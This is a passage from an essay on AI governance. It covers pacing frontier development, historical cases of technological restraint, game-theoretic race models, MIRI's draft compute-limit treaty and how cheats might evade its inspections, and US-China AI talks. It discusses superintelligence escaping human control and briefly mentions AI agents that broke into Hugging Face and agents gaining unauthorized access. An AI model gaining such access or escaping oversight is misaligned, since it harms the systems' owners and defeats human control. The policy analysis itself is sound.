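In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. It is hard to decide which work should count toward the limit. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but then companies could not use their spare computing power for safety research. A narrower rule would tempt companies to relabel capabilities work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because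 they consider it worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to restrict work that doesn't.

The idea spread among AI company staff before their employers adopted it. Constantin reports that 1,134 of them, including people at OpenAI, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which warned that AI could advance faster than researchers' ability to understand and control it. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination, and international cooperation. Altman replied that he agreed.

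Amodei went further on 30 November, hours before OpenAI published its essay. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that he called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Some reports described this postponement as a "halt". Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

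Fourteen days is a modest delay now, but it would matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. Suppose each new model takes 60 days to produce its successor, and the wait adds its full length to that cycle. The cycle would then take 74 days, about a quarter longer. If AI later cut the work to two days, the same wait would stretch the cycle to 16 days, eight times as long. A fixed wait therefore limits the speed of the runaway process that Good described, but has no effect on how far it eventually goes.

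### Which of these positions are conservative

Aguirre holds all four commitments of technological conservatism. He puts the burden of proof on developers, treats building AGI as a momentous and irreversible decision, requires human control, and thinks that AGI and superintelligence fail that requirement. He would accept a later decision to build them, but only once the requirement had been met.

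OpenAI's position is only partly conservative. Its second principle puts the burden of proof on developers at every threshold, and it says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. It also accepts that a system vastly beyond human understanding might not stay under human control, however well aligned. But it expects that some form of superintelligence would, and it considers it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI. Because OpenAI does not quantify its capability ceiling, it is impossible to tell how much it would give up.

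Suleyman also makes control a condition, and disagrees only with the claim that AGI cannot meet it. His 2025 essay came close to Aguirre's position, but he differs from Aguirre in hoping for AGI within a few years.

Amodei's pacing is not conservative by this definition. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that careful developers can make the risks of AI "very small" though never zero. He is judging how much risk is acceptable, and slower development is a way to reduce the risk before going ahead. A technological conservative could still support pacing because it gives people time to learn, but would disagree with Amodei if a superintelligence were ready and nobody could show that people would remain in control of it.

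### Limits that suit the companies

Critics suspect that AI companies propose only limits they can accept. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that in 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called for strict oversight of superintelligence but warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". All of OpenAI's products at the time were below that bar. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* makes a similar complaint about the November 2026 essay. The essay mentions no law, and OpenAI had announced more powerful models in the months after it suspended training.

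Anthropic is open to the same charge. thezvi found that Anthropic told investors, in the documents for its stock-market listing, that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Amodei argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to act responsibly by doing so itself, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. thezvi objects that Anthropic's safety standards are inadequate and that it is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race.

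The companies' actions provide some evidence against the charge. Publishing perplexity scores showed competitors how far OpenAI had got, and Anthropic's delay will give its rivals at least six weeks. A self-interested motive also doesn't make an argument wrong. Anthropic might gain if the industry rejected OpenAI's measure, but Pachocki himself had admitted the weakness that Kaplan pointed out.

Whether a ceiling would favour OpenAI depends on where it is set. Lower scores are better on this measure, so a ceiling of 0.76 would have stopped OpenAI from improving its pretraining while leaving Microsoft, at 0.819, plenty of room to catch up. A ceiling well below OpenAI's best score would not restrict it for now. OpenAI could better answer its critics by proposing a limit that its own next model would break.

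## Whether restraint could be enforced, and who would hold the power

A capability ceiling works only if companies and countries respect it, and many people in the industry doubt that they would. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that superintelligence was inevitable because its benefits are enormous, its cost keeps falling and many people are trying to build it. According to The Decoder, they thought stopping it would take something like a "global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

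Calling superintelligence "inevitable" could mean that somebody will build it eventually, or that governments cannot delay it even for a few decades. Nobody can test the first claim. But a conditional prohibition only has to last until researchers learn how to control superintelligence, and earlier technologies provide some evidence about whether such a delay is possible.

### Three cases of restraint

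In 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create new germs. Biologists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and drew up voluntary guidelines that allowed most of the work to resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The main American funder of medical research then made similar rules a condition of its grants.

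The biologists in the Asilomar case gave up at most a year or two of some experiments. Funders and colleagues could check on them without international inspectors, because the field was small and relied on public money. AI companies compete for much larger rewards and do not depend on grants. Regulators relaxed the Asilomar rules within a few years, once experience showed that the experiments were safer than people had feared. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause followed by trial and error, but a poor one for a long ban on something that people cannot safely try.

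The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention but secretly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

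Joy cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as proof that relinquishment could work. But the United States already had nuclear weapons, and its generals doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle. A superintelligence would be much harder to give up if governments expected it to win wars. Inspection might be easier, though, because the largest AI models need huge buildings full of specialised chips, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

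Human reproductive cloning is the most successful of the three cases. Scottish scientists produced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many countries then banned the cloning of children, although the United States never passed a federal ban. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has proved that they cloned a child. Technical difficulty is probably not the only reason, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

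Giving up human cloning was a small sacrifice because few people wanted a cloned child. Medical regulators could inspect clinics, and a DNA test would expose a clone. AI is different because almost every company and government wants more of it. Wide agreement also doesn't always stop a determined individual. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, despite a broad consensus that nobody should try it yet. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but if someone violated a ban on superintelligence even once, there might be no court left to punish them.

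These cases are evidence that people can delay a technology, but none of them shows that countries will give up something they expect to make them much more powerful. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons comes closer. It has 191 parties, and most experts think it has kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. The world has so far survived those failures, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that it could not risk even one with superintelligence.

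### Two models of a race

Whether states would keep to an agreement depends partly on what they expect to gain by breaking it. Suppose states A and B each choose to race for superintelligence or hold back. The scores below are invented. Higher is better, and A's score comes first in each pair.

If the winner controls the superintelligence, the scores might look like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
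|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If nobody can control a superintelligence, only the score for racing alone changes:

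| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that races still gets 1, because weaker systems bring it money and military advantages before it loses control. But A now has no reason to race if it expects B to hold back. This is a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is stable if each state trusts the other enough, but without that trust they both race.

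With these scores, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too. If superintelligence would kill everyone soon after a state built it, the short-lived advantage of racing would be worth almost nothing, and an even lower chance would be enough for A to hold back.

In practice, nobody knows which table is right. Let p be the probability that nobody could control a superintelligence, and q the probability that B holds back. A then expects 3q from holding back. From racing, it expects (5 − 4p)q + (1 − q). Holding back is better when p is above one half and

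q > 1 / (4p − 1).

If A is certain that nobody could control it, q must be above 33%. If A puts that probability at 75%, q must be above 50%, and if A puts it at 50% or less, no amount of trust is enough.

### What the argument about China depends on

Supporters of racing China usually assume that the winner would control the AI it built. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are already using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That lead is a good defence only if the laboratories can control their own models.

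Aguirre rejects that assumption. He argues that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built it. Some people building advanced AI have similar doubts. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. If Aguirre and Wang are right, Americans would be no better off if the United States won the race than if China did.

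Both sides may be right about different systems. People can mostly control today's AI, so a lead in cyberattack or weapons software helps the country that has it. The first table fits that contest, and the second may fit superintelligence. Each state would then have a reason to race until just before control fails, but nobody knows where that point is, which is a good reason to set a limit well below it.

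Both tables give the lowest score to a state that holds back alone. The agreement's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce a ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A technological conservative who wants only a national ban therefore has to explain what it would achieve beyond a short delay.

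Racing may also be less attractive than the first table suggests. Aguirre warns that a major power would try to stop a rival from building something that could give it a decisive military advantage. If either China or America threatened to bomb the other's data centres, the score for racing alone could fall well below 5.

A treaty could deliberately lower the score for racing alone, so people who believe the first table can support one too. Suppose the parties punish a cheat by lowering its score by 4 points. Racing alone would then score less on average than mutual restraint if they caught cheats more than half the time. But they would have to catch the cheat before it built a superintelligence, because a state that controlled one could probably ignore sanctions.

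### What inspectors would check

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Its draft agreement of November 2025 would limit the computing that developers use in training:

| Size of a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
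| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |

By 2025, companies had already trained some models with more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using those models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Countries have agreed before to limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

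To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Countries would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Each site would have to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights, so that inspectors could reach it.

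American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any medium-sized training run in writing before it began. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Nobody could remove chips from the system by claiming they were broken, because a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

The cluster limit would make illegal training slow. Sixteen H100s together perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the real times would be longer. Anyone who wanted to train a very large model quickly and illegally would need thousands of chips, and a building full of them uses enough electricity to attract attention.

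### Where a cheat could hide

Better training methods are the biggest threat to this scheme. The MIRI draft assumes that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer would need one twenty-seventh as much, so the two-year run on 16 chips would take about 27 days. A small company could do it without breaking the cluster limit.

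Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Another discovery of that size could make the limits far too loose before inspectors knew about it.

MIRI would therefore also restrict research into more capable general AI. This would be much harder to verify, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere and write it on a single page. MIRI argues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can keep that many people quiet for years.

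The huge number of chips already sold is a further problem, because inspectors cannot check a chip without knowing where it is. If countries declared their chips voluntarily, each would suspect the others of hiding some. A cheat might also spread a training run across many small sites. To prevent this, the draft limits each cluster's memory and counts sites with fast enough links as one cluster, but developers might learn to train over slower links.

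The draft mostly controls training. If someone had already trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also have to control who ran it, which would require much more intrusive checks. In 2025, the drafters thought their scheme would be technically good enough if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that this could change. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the following summer were models a company had already trained.

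The United States and China would also be the first members of the council that oversees the agreement. The council would approve surprise inspections, and its decisions would need consensus. This seems to let either country block an official inspection of itself, though both could still use their own satellites and spies. If they found a violation, they could start with sanctions and then disrupt the project by other means. The agreement would therefore ultimately depend on two nuclear powers being willing to confront each other.

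### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States are far from any such agreement. When their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and complained about restrictions on chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, says Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". Later in 2024, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

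The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In September, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

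Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so his praise for it does not necessarily mean that he supports building machines far more capable than people.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining access to systems without permission. The channel would therefore cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not stop either country from training the next model.

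Bessent said in November he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that officials might also discuss what to do about uncontrollable agents. These are modest aims, but shared tests could help each government judge whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is more likely if both reach the same answer and each knows the other has too.

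Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to a Chinese state news agency report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The military agreement is weak for now. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do, since an officer who approves every recommendation within a second has little control. China's armed forces want AI because it could help them act faster than an enemy, which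 gives commanders on both sides a reason to limit the time humans spend on each decision.

The United States is far from accepting limits on AI itself. According to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), Trump told the Shenzhen summit that same week that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he added that people must manage its "bad elements" carefully. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

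Controls on chips could help or hinder a treaty. They give American officials practice in tracking chips, a skill that treaty inspectors would need. But they confirm Beijing's suspicion that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in December.

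### Surveillance and concentrated power

Even if governments could enforce a ban, some people fear the state that would do it. Peter Thiel put this fear in religious terms in lectures and interviews in 2025, arguing that the Antichrist, the tyrant of Christian prophecy, would take power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising to prevent it. He counts fear of AI among the fears that could lead people to accept a world government. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, so he is an unlikely critic of surveillance. But the worry doesn't depend on him or his religion, because frightened people do sometimes give governments powers that outlast the danger.

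In 2019 Bostrom considered what a society would have to do if any individual could make a technology that destroys civilisation. One possibility he described was for everybody to wear a device with cameras and microphones, which would alert the authorities to suspicious behaviour. If anybody with a laptop could build a superintelligence, enforcing a ban might require similar surveillance.

For now, nobody could develop AGI or superintelligence on a laptop. Aguirre argues that because a handful of companies make the specialised chips needed, governments can enforce limits through the supply chain, partly with security features built into the chips. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan. Inspectors would monitor data centres rather than people, much as nuclear inspectors monitor more than 700 facilities worldwide without most people ever meeting an inspector. This is a good answer to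 the claim that any ban would require a police state.

It may not remain a good answer, because ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous if training methods keep improving. The MIRI agreement says that monitoring them would probably be impossible and that trying to would be morally undesirable. It would restrict research partly to keep training methods from improving that far. Governments would avoid watching everybody's computer by watching thousands or tens of thousands of researchers and telling them what they may not study. That would be a serious restriction on those researchers' free inquiry, though a much smaller one than Bostrom's cameras. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever's objection will also become stronger the longer governments wait, because there will be more chips to find and better methods to suppress.

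Human control of AI can itself be dangerous. A perfectly controllable AI system obeys whoever controls it, even a dictator. A superintelligence could be fully under human control even if only three people controlled it. If controllability is valuable because it lets people correct mistakes, then it also matters which people can make the corrections.

MIRI's drafters use this point to argue for a ban. If a company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, they think, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. A ban would at least give societies time to decide who should control it. An opponent can reply that several companies are competing, so none of them would dominate, but this fits poorly with the usual argument for racing China, which assumes that the winner will gain a decisive advantage. The same could be true of a company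 that wins.

The draft agreement would also concentrate power, but in governments. The United States and China could each veto changes to the rules, while other countries could join the council only by invitation. Countries that refused to sign would lose access to large numbers of AI chips. This falls well short of the consent of the world's population that Haggstrom demands, and of the central UN role that China says it wants. The Chinese government, which already watches its citizens closely, would also have to track AI researchers. The suggested safeguards are narrow legal powers and transparency, but nobody could be confident that a one-party state would respect them.

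Technological conservatives ought to apply Burke's test to these plans by asking how people could correct them. The draft includes some good provisions for this. The head of its technical body could serve at most two four-year terms, and any emergency change to the limits would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Lifting the whole prohibition would be harder. If that also needed the council's consensus, either superpower could keep the controls in place long after scientists thought them unnecessary. A country could withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but its withdrawal might restart the race.
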